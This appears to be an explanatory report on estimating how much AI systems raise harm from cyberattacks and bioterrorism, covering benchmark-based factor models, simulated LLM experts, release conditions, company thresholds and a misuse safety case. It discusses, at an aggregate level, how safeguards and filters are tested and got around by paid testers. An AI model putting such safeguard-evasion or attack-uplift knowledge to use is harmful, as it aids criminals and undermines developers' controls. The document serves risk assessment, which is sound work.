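To find risk indicators, Murray and colleagues looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the tests were multiple choice or another AI system marked the answers. They kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Its tasks have no reliable ranking, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank them in four ways, combined the lists, and asked an expert to check part of the result.

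Each factor depends on one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench is a good match for breaking into a network because its tasks involve exploiting internet-facing software. Neither benchmark matches the extortion stage. Murray and colleagues use Cybench there because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an attacker can encrypt the victim's data, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

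Murray and colleagues also had to convert an AI system's score into a position on the difficulty ranking. For BountyBench they used OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, the best performer they knew of, which had solved five tasks. Counting from the easiest of the 47 tasks, these were at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. They then added up positions from the easiest task, 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, for as long as the total stayed below 113. The total reached 105 at position 14, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The experts' estimates therefore describe a hypothetical system that masters tasks in order of difficulty, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge real systems don't do.

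### Asking experts about uplift

SaferAI had already tried linking a benchmark to a factor in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The study linked the Cybench benchmark to the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had estimated this chance at 25 per cent without AI. In a two-hour online workshop, cybersecurity experts went through five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty and estimated the chance of success if each task were the hardest an AI system could solve. Their estimates were 30 to 35 per cent for the models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

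Much of that last range comes from a split between two discussion groups. Only five people's answers remained for the harder tasks, because two participants had left early and two had misunderstood the question. On the fourth task, the three people in one group gave 55 to 60 per cent, and the two in the other both gave 33 per cent. The group with the higher estimates argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI system that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other group argued that competition tasks are neat and isolated, while someone making real malware has to deal with many connected problems. Recruiting more experts would narrow the statistical error but would not settle whether the benchmark measures the right thing. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time simply because the tasks kept getting harder.

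For the full study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked only on ransomware against small firms, but each still had to give 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI capability, with each stage of the attack counted as a separate factor. To keep the number down, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about stages that already had a baseline probability of 85 per cent or more.

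Each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. They first did this alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed their answers in an online meeting run by superforecasters (people with an exceptional record at forecasting). Afterwards, each expert revised their estimates alone, with no requirement to agree.

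In discussion, the experts gave reasons for their estimates. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because a newcomer's main obstacle is getting a ransomware operator to accept them. LockBit, for instance, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without an operator. AI might let a gang attack more often by doing the slow technical work, but a gang may not want the extra attention that more attacks would bring. Many found it hard to say what a hacking benchmark score implied about negotiating a ransom.

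Experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1. Some answers also appeared to be mistakes. One expert gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to one factor.

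Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group average, as they should if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were evidently much surer of their unusual views than others, although an unusual view can be right.

### Simulated experts

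Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken thousands more estimates from a small pool of specialists, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts instead. They had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as each of five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The model received the baseline, worked through what the benchmark task required, and gave an estimate with a range. They ran only one round because further rounds had not improved the answers in early trials. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones.

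*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models might give useful estimates if they see the same evidence as human experts, because they have absorbed a large technical literature. It adds that the models are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates and that others can inspect their written reasoning.

Murray and colleagues could compare simulated and human experts only for ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70 per cent. If the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per success were each 70 per cent too low, annual harm would be 97 per cent too low. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If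 the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be serious underestimates.

The simulated experts' caution could come partly from their instructions. The description of a network defence specialist lists "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities" as a bias, and another expert is described as "risk-averse". The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but one model played all five roles, so their opinions were hardly independent. More worryingly, they sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI system, even though the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have been responding to how relevant each task seemed, or may have estimated the tasks' difficulty more accurately than their ranking did.

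### Running the simulation

The final step combines these ranges. Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each expert's answers for each factor. The simulation then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. Using one expert for each draw means that if someone expects AI to help attackers at every point, those views stay together. After 100,000 repetitions, the results form a distribution of annual harm.

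For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' answers gave the following most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The last column is for an AI system that could complete nearly every task in both benchmarks.

| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that nearly completes both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
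| Recovery cost per success (dollars) | 650,000 (300,000–1.5 million) | 703,000 (279,000–1.8 million) | 761,000 (381,000–1.5 million) |

The chance of success is harder to compare. For the AI of October 2025, multiplying the most likely values of the nine stages gives about 11 per cent, up from 6.4 per cent. But the most common value in the simulation is only 1.6 per cent, because one or two low draws are enough to make the whole product small.

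The same thing happens to annual harm. Its most common simulated value with the AI of October 2025 is 103 million dollars, almost the same as the baseline of 102 million, even though the most likely value of every factor in the table has risen. The two figures aren't comparable, because the baseline comes from multiplying the most likely value of each factor, while the simulated figure is the most common value of the product itself. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the means of the two distributions.

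The mean doesn't show how uncertain the result is. The 5th percentile for annual harm with the AI of October 2025 is $9 million and the 95th is $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. All four factors contribute about equally to this spread, so better data on one of them would narrow it only a little.

### Results for the nine scenarios

With the AI of October 2025, mean annual harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios.

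| Attacker | Target | Attack | Change in mean annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Redirecting invoice payments | Up, the largest rise |
| Crew of one to three | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Up |
| Crew of one to three | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Banks, retailers, internet companies | Overloading online services | Up |
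| Gang of about ten | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Up |
| Gang of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Down |
| State-level hackers | Regional electricity company | Sabotage | Up |
| State-level hackers | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage | Up |
| Top state hackers | Defence contractor | Espionage | Down |

The simulated experts attributed the large rise for amateurs to AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. Otherwise, there was no clear relation in the models between an attacker's skill and the uplift. Harm was higher still with the more capable AI. In the sabotage of large electricity companies, for example, the simulated experts thought that the AI of October 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system able to complete the benchmarks probably could.

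The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers move to bigger targets. More ransomware gangs went after small firms, while the number going after large ones hardly changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

### Which factors account for the uplift

Murray and colleagues divide the change in harm among the four factors with Shapley values, a device from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Because they apply it to the logarithm of harm, each Shapley value is simply the logarithm of that factor's ratio to its baseline. They then scale the results:

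share of a factor = 100 × ln(ratio for that factor) ÷ sum of |ln(ratio)| over all four factors

The vertical bars mean that falls count as positive numbers in the sum. Suppose AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, attempts per actor by 1.2, the chance of success by 0.8 and the damage by 1.1. The shares are 45, 20, −25 and 11 per cent. They add up to 100, apart from rounding, only if we ignore the minus sign. This method makes it easy to compare scenarios in which some factors fall, but it hides the size of the overall change, because the shares add up to the same total whether harm rises by 3 per cent or tenfold.

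No single factor accounted for most of the change in every scenario. The factor that mattered most in one scenario could be negligible or negative in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts gave reasons for this that resembled the humans' doubts, namely that more attacks raise the risk of detection and that attackers lack the infrastructure to run them. If these results hold up, defenders can't focus on the same factor in every case. Murray and colleagues suggest that AI increases both the number and the quality of attacks.

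### Why harm fell in two scenarios

The falls for ransomware against large firms and for espionage are surprising, because an attacker who finds that AI gets in the way can stop using it. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations, which they think work together. The first is that the simulated experts, in their written reasons, argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The second is that small falls in each factor compound when the factors are multiplied. If all four factors fall by 5 per cent, harm falls by 19 per cent, and all four did fall in the espionage scenario.

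The other explanation has nothing to do with attackers. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical. This can lower the mean even if the most likely value goes up. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a curve with this mean:

mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) ÷ 6

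Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a minimum of 0, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 80, which gives a mean of 20. If a simulated expert thinks AI will attract a few more attackers and answers 5, 11 and 20 for the same three values, the mean is 11.5. The model then records a fall of more than 40 per cent, although the expert predicted a small rise.

The published results don't show how much each explanation contributes. A change in the width of a range could produce the falls, so they aren't evidence that AI hinders skilled attackers. The narrowing also affected individual factors in several other scenarios, where rises in other factors outweighed it, so the estimated uplift in those scenarios is probably too low. Having the simulated experts estimate the baseline too, instead of giving it to them, would help to separate the two effects.

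### What the numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts of real losses. The estimates assume that all the attackers in a scenario have unrestricted access to the AI system and make full use of it, and that defenders don't respond. They exclude entirely new kinds of attack, which have no baseline to multiply. Because each scenario is narrow, the nine together don't give a total for cybercrime.

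They do think the models can help with comparisons, such as which kinds of attack to guard against first. That is reasonable where a difference is large and the written reasons support it, as with amateurs and phishing. It is less safe where the ranking of two scenarios could depend on how wide the simulated experts happened to make their ranges. The clearest benefit so far is locating disagreements. Two experts who might once have argued about whether AI makes ransomware worse can now argue about whether a gang's number of attacks depends more on its technical staff or on its fear of the police.

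In 2026 SaferAI restated the method in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and answered criticism in the comments. It called the reliance on two benchmarks probably the main limitation, since experts had complained that some benchmark tasks had little to do with the stage they were estimating. SaferAI is adding other risk indicators, including tests in simulated computer networks, records of how AI systems behave during tasks, and incident reports. It also acknowledged that the models treat the factors as independent. It is pursuing a more qualitative approach to the risk that people lose control of AI systems. It would also like to ask experts to estimate total harm directly, to check the product of the factors, but hasn't yet had the time or the money to pay them.

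## How does a product of factors become a risk threshold for releasing a model?

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, but a company with a finished model still has to decide whether to release it. The largest developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for extra safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares these with risk thresholds, which limit the harm itself. Other industries already use risk thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely.

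Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. They also warn that companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that a company first state how much risk it would accept, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. The company would then base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, attempts the second step for cyberattacks with a simplified version of SaferAI's method.

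### Why the companies' thresholds are hard to compare

The paper compared how three companies handled cyber thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold applied to a model that gave attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical. A model reached High if it removed bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reached Critical if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its policy without ever setting a threshold for them.

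Google DeepMind's threshold describes an outcome and OpenAI's describe abilities, so a model can reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Meta's thresholds also describe outcomes, such as large-scale fraud, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). Companies also often rely on their own unpublished tests, so outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold. The July paper warns that one company could adopt a weak threshold and claim to have made much the same commitments as its rivals, pressuring them to relax theirs. It proposes a common minimum that outsiders can audit and any company can exceed, with expected annual harm as the common unit.

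### One pathway worked through

The model divides cyberattacks into ten pathways, from phishing by unskilled criminals to national-scale attacks by states:

harm on a pathway = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

added harm = release multiplier × sum over pathways of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

The release multiplier is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public interface. Consider ransomware attacks on large firms. Without AI, the authors assume 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed, at a cost of 4 million dollars each. That is 100 billion dollars a year. They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assume that attackers make 10 per cent more attempts and that 60 per cent of the extra attempts succeed:

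5,000 extra attempts × 0.60 × 4 million dollars = 12 billion dollars a year

Subtracting the baseline cancels out the original 50,000 attempts, because the authors assume that AI doesn't help with them. This assumption is generous: if the existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60 per cent of the time, the added harm on this pathway would be 32 billion dollars.

| Pathway | Harm without AI (billion dollars) | Extra attempts per year | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Added harm (billion dollars) |
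|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 | 16 million | 0.12 | 19.20 |
| Common malware | 40 | 3 million | 0.12 | 7.20 |
| Business email fraud | 85 | 300,000 | 0.20 | 15.00 |
| Ransomware, small and medium-sized firms | 55 | 50,000 | 0.30 | 8.25 |
| Ransomware, large firms | 100 | 5,000 | 0.60 | 12.00 |
| Data theft and extortion, large firms | 50 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| Unknown flaws used against well-defended organisations | 25 | 125 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
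| Attacks through software suppliers | 35 | 35 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 18 | 1.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 0.24 | 0.001 | under 0.01 |
| Total | 500 | | | 67.90 |

On the last four pathways, the extra attempts succeed far less often than existing ones, because the authors expect AI to attract less skilled attackers who mostly fail. On the first six, AI raises the chance of success. If existing attackers also succeeded at the higher rates on those six pathways, the total would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

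### The baseline of 500 billion dollars

The total for harm without AI comes from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that they reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined three sources of their own. Two were victim surveys, one of British businesses and one of individual Americans, which they scaled up to the whole world. The third was global spending on cybersecurity. They estimated the total at about 500 billion dollars a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

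In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints reporting losses of 16.6 billion dollars, about a thirtieth of the global estimate. The FBI's figure covers only what victims reported to one American agency, while the global estimate includes unreported losses, the cost of responding to attacks, and spending on defence, though it leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. A forecaster who used the FBI's total as a worldwide baseline would assume a reporting propensity of 100 per cent.

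The 500 billion dollars includes defence spending, such as security software, which firms pay for whether or not anyone breaks in. But the ten pathways assign the entire amount to successful attacks, so each extra success adds some security spending that it may not have caused.

The numbers for the ten pathways were also chosen to add up to 500 billion dollars, and some look implausible. They imply about seven attacks a year on critical infrastructure or whole countries, costing 3 billion dollars or more each on average, which seems far too many. Ransomware against small and medium-sized firms accounts for 55 billion dollars. SaferAI estimated that about 700 criminal affiliates rent ransomware. Even if each were a ten-person gang that attacked only small firms, SaferAI's values for the other factors would give only about 7 billion dollars.

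### Release conditions

The release multiplier is supposed to capture how much of a model's ability attackers can actually use. The authors break it down further:

release multiplier = access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who can get hold of the model. The next three terms cover how much of its ability they can use, how much they can do with it in a given time, and how often they avoid detection. The formula adds leakage because people may steal the model or insiders may misuse it. For vetted access, the access term ranges from 0.01 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass identity checks, to nearly 1 for state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

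The added harm under each release condition is as follows, in billions of dollars a year, for three values of the baseline.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Baseline 100 | Baseline 500 | Baseline 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | 2 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 1 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
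| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

The authors cite no evidence for any of the multipliers. Anthropic has since published a partial test of its own release conditions. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Under the safeguards for the general public, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the safeguards for vetted defensive teams, and 34 succeeded under those for organisations approved to carry out simulated attacks. The success rate without safeguards was 67.6 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

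These results suggest that filters can remove far more of a model's usefulness for complex attacks than the 40 to 55 per cent assumed in the multipliers for filtered access. Filters may do less against phishing, because a fraudulent email can look like an ordinary one. The trials also don't measure how often a criminal could pass Anthropic's vetting, so they leave out the access term.

### Comparison with SB 53

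The authors judge whether the added harm is acceptable by comparing it with a figure in SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It doesn't prohibit releasing a model above that level. The authors note that it penalises developers only for failing to follow their own safety frameworks.

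For every baseline in the table, the estimated harm is more than a billion dollars a year under public access and less than that under vetted access. At the central estimate, safeguards would have to cut the harm to 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring it down to a billion. The figure is about 7 per cent for the lowest baseline and 0.7 per cent for the highest.

Anthropic's 50 blocked attempts are too few to establish a reduction that large. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of nearly 6 per cent would produce no successes in 50 attempts about one time in twenty. Anthropic would need about 300 attempts without a success to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the filters had cut the success rate from 67.6 per cent to about 1 per cent, which is 1.5 per cent of its original level.

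The comparison is loose because SB 53 refers to one incident, while the model adds up a year of incidents. The paper acknowledges this and uses a billion dollars only as a rough reference point. Most of the model's total comes from huge numbers of small crimes. Only the last two pathways have an average cost per success above a billion dollars, and on those the model implies one extra success about every 380 years. It also implies one extra attack through a software supplier about every three years, at an average cost of 500 million dollars, and some of those attacks might cost more than a billion. To estimate the risk that SB 53 describes, a forecaster would need to know how widely damage varies between attacks, as well as the average.

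### What the estimate can support

Only two of the main inputs, the global baseline and the 60 per cent success rate, rest on outside measurements. The success rate comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network, in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six of ten trials. An earlier evaluation found three in ten. The authors chose the attack volumes, the other success rates and the release multipliers themselves. They call these values illustrative and say the results should not decide whether a company releases a model.

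Using the simulation result as a real-world success rate is questionable. The paper also estimates that rate by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack, taken mostly from SaferAI's ransomware model, which gives 8.4 per cent. The paper describes the sevenfold gap between the two estimates as unresolved. With the lower figure, the two pathways that depend on the simulation would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

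The total would still be about 52 billion dollars, because most of it doesn't depend on the simulation. A model that never completed the simulated attack would add 49.9 billion dollars by the same calculation, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and simpler attacks. The authors assumed the growth in those crimes rather than inferring it from any test of what AI can do. The figure of 67.9 billion therefore gives little information about how dangerous Mythos Preview is compared with a weaker model.

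The authors tested two of their assumptions. Changing the baseline moves the added harm under public access between 13.6 and 135.8 billion dollars. They also considered the case where AI helps defenders against the four pathways with less skilled attackers. If this help removes 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the added harm from those pathways, the total falls to 55.5, 43.1 or 30.7 billion dollars. Removing all of that harm leaves about 18 billion.

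This second test is too narrow, because better defences would also stop attacks that would have happened without AI. If AI helped defenders prevent 12 per cent of all the harm in the model, old and new, annual harm would return to 500 billion. Help Net Security reported that the organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Nobody knows how many attacks this will prevent, but the main estimate sets the benefit to zero, which is clearly wrong for a forecast of total harm.

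The finding that public access adds more than a billion dollars a year is still fairly secure, if it refers only to the harm done by attackers. At the central baseline, the combined effect of the assumptions would have to be 68 times too high to reverse it. But a billion dollars is only 0.2 per cent of the baseline, so the finding shows little more than that AI gives criminals some help. No one could check it against annual totals that are uncertain by hundreds of billions.

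The finding that vetted access is acceptable is much weaker. It would fail if the multipliers were a little over three times too low, and the paper presents it as a target for auditors to test. The model also leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack, and it gives single values where SaferAI ran a simulation to get a range.

### The proposed threshold

Under the proposed threshold, a model would trigger stronger safeguards once it can complete the simulated network attack from start to finish using at most 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). This threshold doesn't use the dollar estimate. Higher thresholds would cover finding unknown flaws and breaking into well-defended targets without human help. The token limit matters because models do better when they can use more tokens. No model released before 2026 had completed the whole attack. GPT-5.5, which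 OpenAI released in April 2026, did so in two of ten trials.

The authors require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky run from triggering the threshold, but it doesn't, because the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose is above zero whenever there is at least one success. With one completion in ten trials, for example, the lower end is about 0.25 per cent. Requiring it to exceed, say, 5 per cent would solve the problem, but the authors would then have to defend the choice of 5 per cent, which they wanted to avoid.

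Any fixed test will also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, points out that cyber thresholds are hard to set because people keep finding new vulnerabilities and patching old ones.

### The companies' policies since then

OpenAI still uses the thresholds from the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and it has now applied the higher one, Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra was at the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI planned to release Astra publicly with limited access to its cyber abilities because the company judged that its safeguards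 sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. In November, it released another model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. OpenAI has also promised to revise the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

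Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, still has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, and it leaves the legal definitions in laws such as SB 53 to separate documents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts GPT-5.5, which triggered OpenAI's safeguards, with Mythos Preview, which triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy. The contrast describes the two policies fairly, but Anthropic does use cyber safeguards. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models block most cyber work, and it at first restricted Mythos to a selected group of organisations that secure critical software.

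The April update to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower tier of thresholds for some risks, though not for cyberattacks. Under the framework, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable partly by considering what other publicly available models can do. If they are about as capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. The formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* doesn't adjust for other models, because it measures harm against a world without AI. If five companies each released an equally capable model, each could correctly say that withdrawing its own would barely reduce the harm, even if the five together added 68 billion dollars of harm a year.

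## Can the factors be estimated for attacks that have almost never happened?

Forecasters of cybercrime can start from victim surveys and complaints to the police. They have almost no such data for biological attacks that start epidemics, because as far as anyone knows no individual or small group has ever carried one out. The same four factors apply, with harm measured in deaths instead of dollars, but forecasters have to estimate them from something other than past attacks.

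### An estimate with six factors

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, did this for attacks by one person or a group of up to five. An attack counts as starting an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The product is:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × chance of laboratory success × chance of operational success × share who try each year × chance that the attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

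Operational success means obtaining materials and avoiding the police. Righetti estimated the factors for three groups of people, first without AI and then with a future AI system that passes two tests. The system must raise the share of science graduates who succeed in the laboratory by 10 percentage points in a controlled trial. It must also help people write attack plans that an expert panel rates as satisfactory. Arrows in the table show what changes with AI.

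| Factor | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Annual chance of an epidemic (product) | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

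(Righetti labels the operational row as the share of people whom someone would catch or stop, but the results with AI fit much better if the figures are success rates.)

The last row adds up to 0.17 per cent a year without AI and 1.4 per cent with it. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation gives 0.15 per cent without AI (90 per cent range 0.02 to 1.4) and 1.05 per cent with it (0.15 to 12.75). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and would rise to 50,000 if AI also helped attackers find pathogens more likely to spread.

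Some of these inputs have a reasonable basis. For the number of biologists, Righetti started with about 2,600 new American PhDs a year and multiplied by 16 for the working-age population, by 0.6 for those who could afford the equipment and by 3.5 for the rest of the world. That gives 87,000, which Righetti rounded to 100,000 and then raised to 150,000 after checking private sources. The report rates the evidence as high for the number of people and for deaths per epidemic, and low for the chance of an epidemic, laboratory success and the share who try. The last two are the only factors in the table that AI changes. Oddly, the table leaves operational success unchanged even for AI that helps with planning.

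If people without the skills are as likely to try as people with them, the table also implies that about 2.6 people worldwide make a serious attempt each year, and that nearly all of them fail. Righetti defines a serious attempt as at least a month's effort. Police and intelligence agencies may know whether that figure is roughly right, although an attempt abandoned in private leaves few traces.

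Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1 per cent a year without AI and 0.6 per cent with it, or 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths. These estimates are weaker support than they seem, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis. The web summary, GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the same two percentages as Righetti's conclusion, and about 10,000 expected deaths a year.

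### Who the attacker would be

In the table, biologists account for about 70 per cent of the risk without AI and 18 per cent with it. An earlier model, in Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), predicts this kind of shift. The paper asks whether many people with few resources pose a greater biological risk than a few people with many. It treats an attack as a chain of independent steps. More powerful actors are much rarer but have a better chance of succeeding at each step. If an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably responsible, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

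In an invented example, 1,000 weak actors each pass any given step of an attack 10 per cent of the time, and one strong actor passes 90 per cent of the time. If the attack has six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.001 for all the weak actors combined and 0.53 for the strong one. With three steps, it is 1 for the weak actors and 0.73 for the strong one. An AI system that removes steps, or makes them easy enough for almost anyone, therefore adds the most expected successes among the weak actors, who are the largest group and the one whose intentions we know least about.

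### Asking for the whole risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent as things stood, 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, and 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. With both safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the median fell back to 0.4 per cent.

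Strangely, a good score on a written test raised the forecast more than AI that gets half of all non-experts through the laboratory work. Experts who multiplied factors would probably have noticed this. The survey is also not an independent check on Righetti's figures, because Righetti estimated several factors from the same participants' answers.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers are taken literally, their forecast for 2028 should then have risen to 1.5 per cent. But an expert who learns that AI passed a test five years early might reasonably conclude that the test was easier than it looked, and lower their estimate of how much passing it raises the risk.

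### How much effort an attack takes

Righetti's estimate of the laboratory success rate depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti used past plots, surveys, and studies of dieting and gym membership to estimate that the number of people still trying halves each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in a month, about 32 per cent would put in three months, 8 per cent a year and 4 per cent two years, so AI that helps only the most patient attackers would help very few people.

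Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build their whole model around effort. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. Theirs uses this formula:

annual risk = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. A developer calculates the risk with and without the AI system and subtracts. AI can change only p(t), by reducing the effort needed to reach a given chance of success. Safeguards add back some of that effort, because attackers lose time getting around them. The developer measures the lost time by paying testers to try to get around the safeguards.

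In this invented example, safeguards triple the time an attacker needs:

| Effort before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without AI | With AI, no safeguards | With AI and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 20% | 3% | 20% | 5% |
| Average over attempts | | 0.75% | 6% | 1.3% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the uplift. An attacker who spends nine months working against them gets only as far as one who faces no safeguards would get in three.

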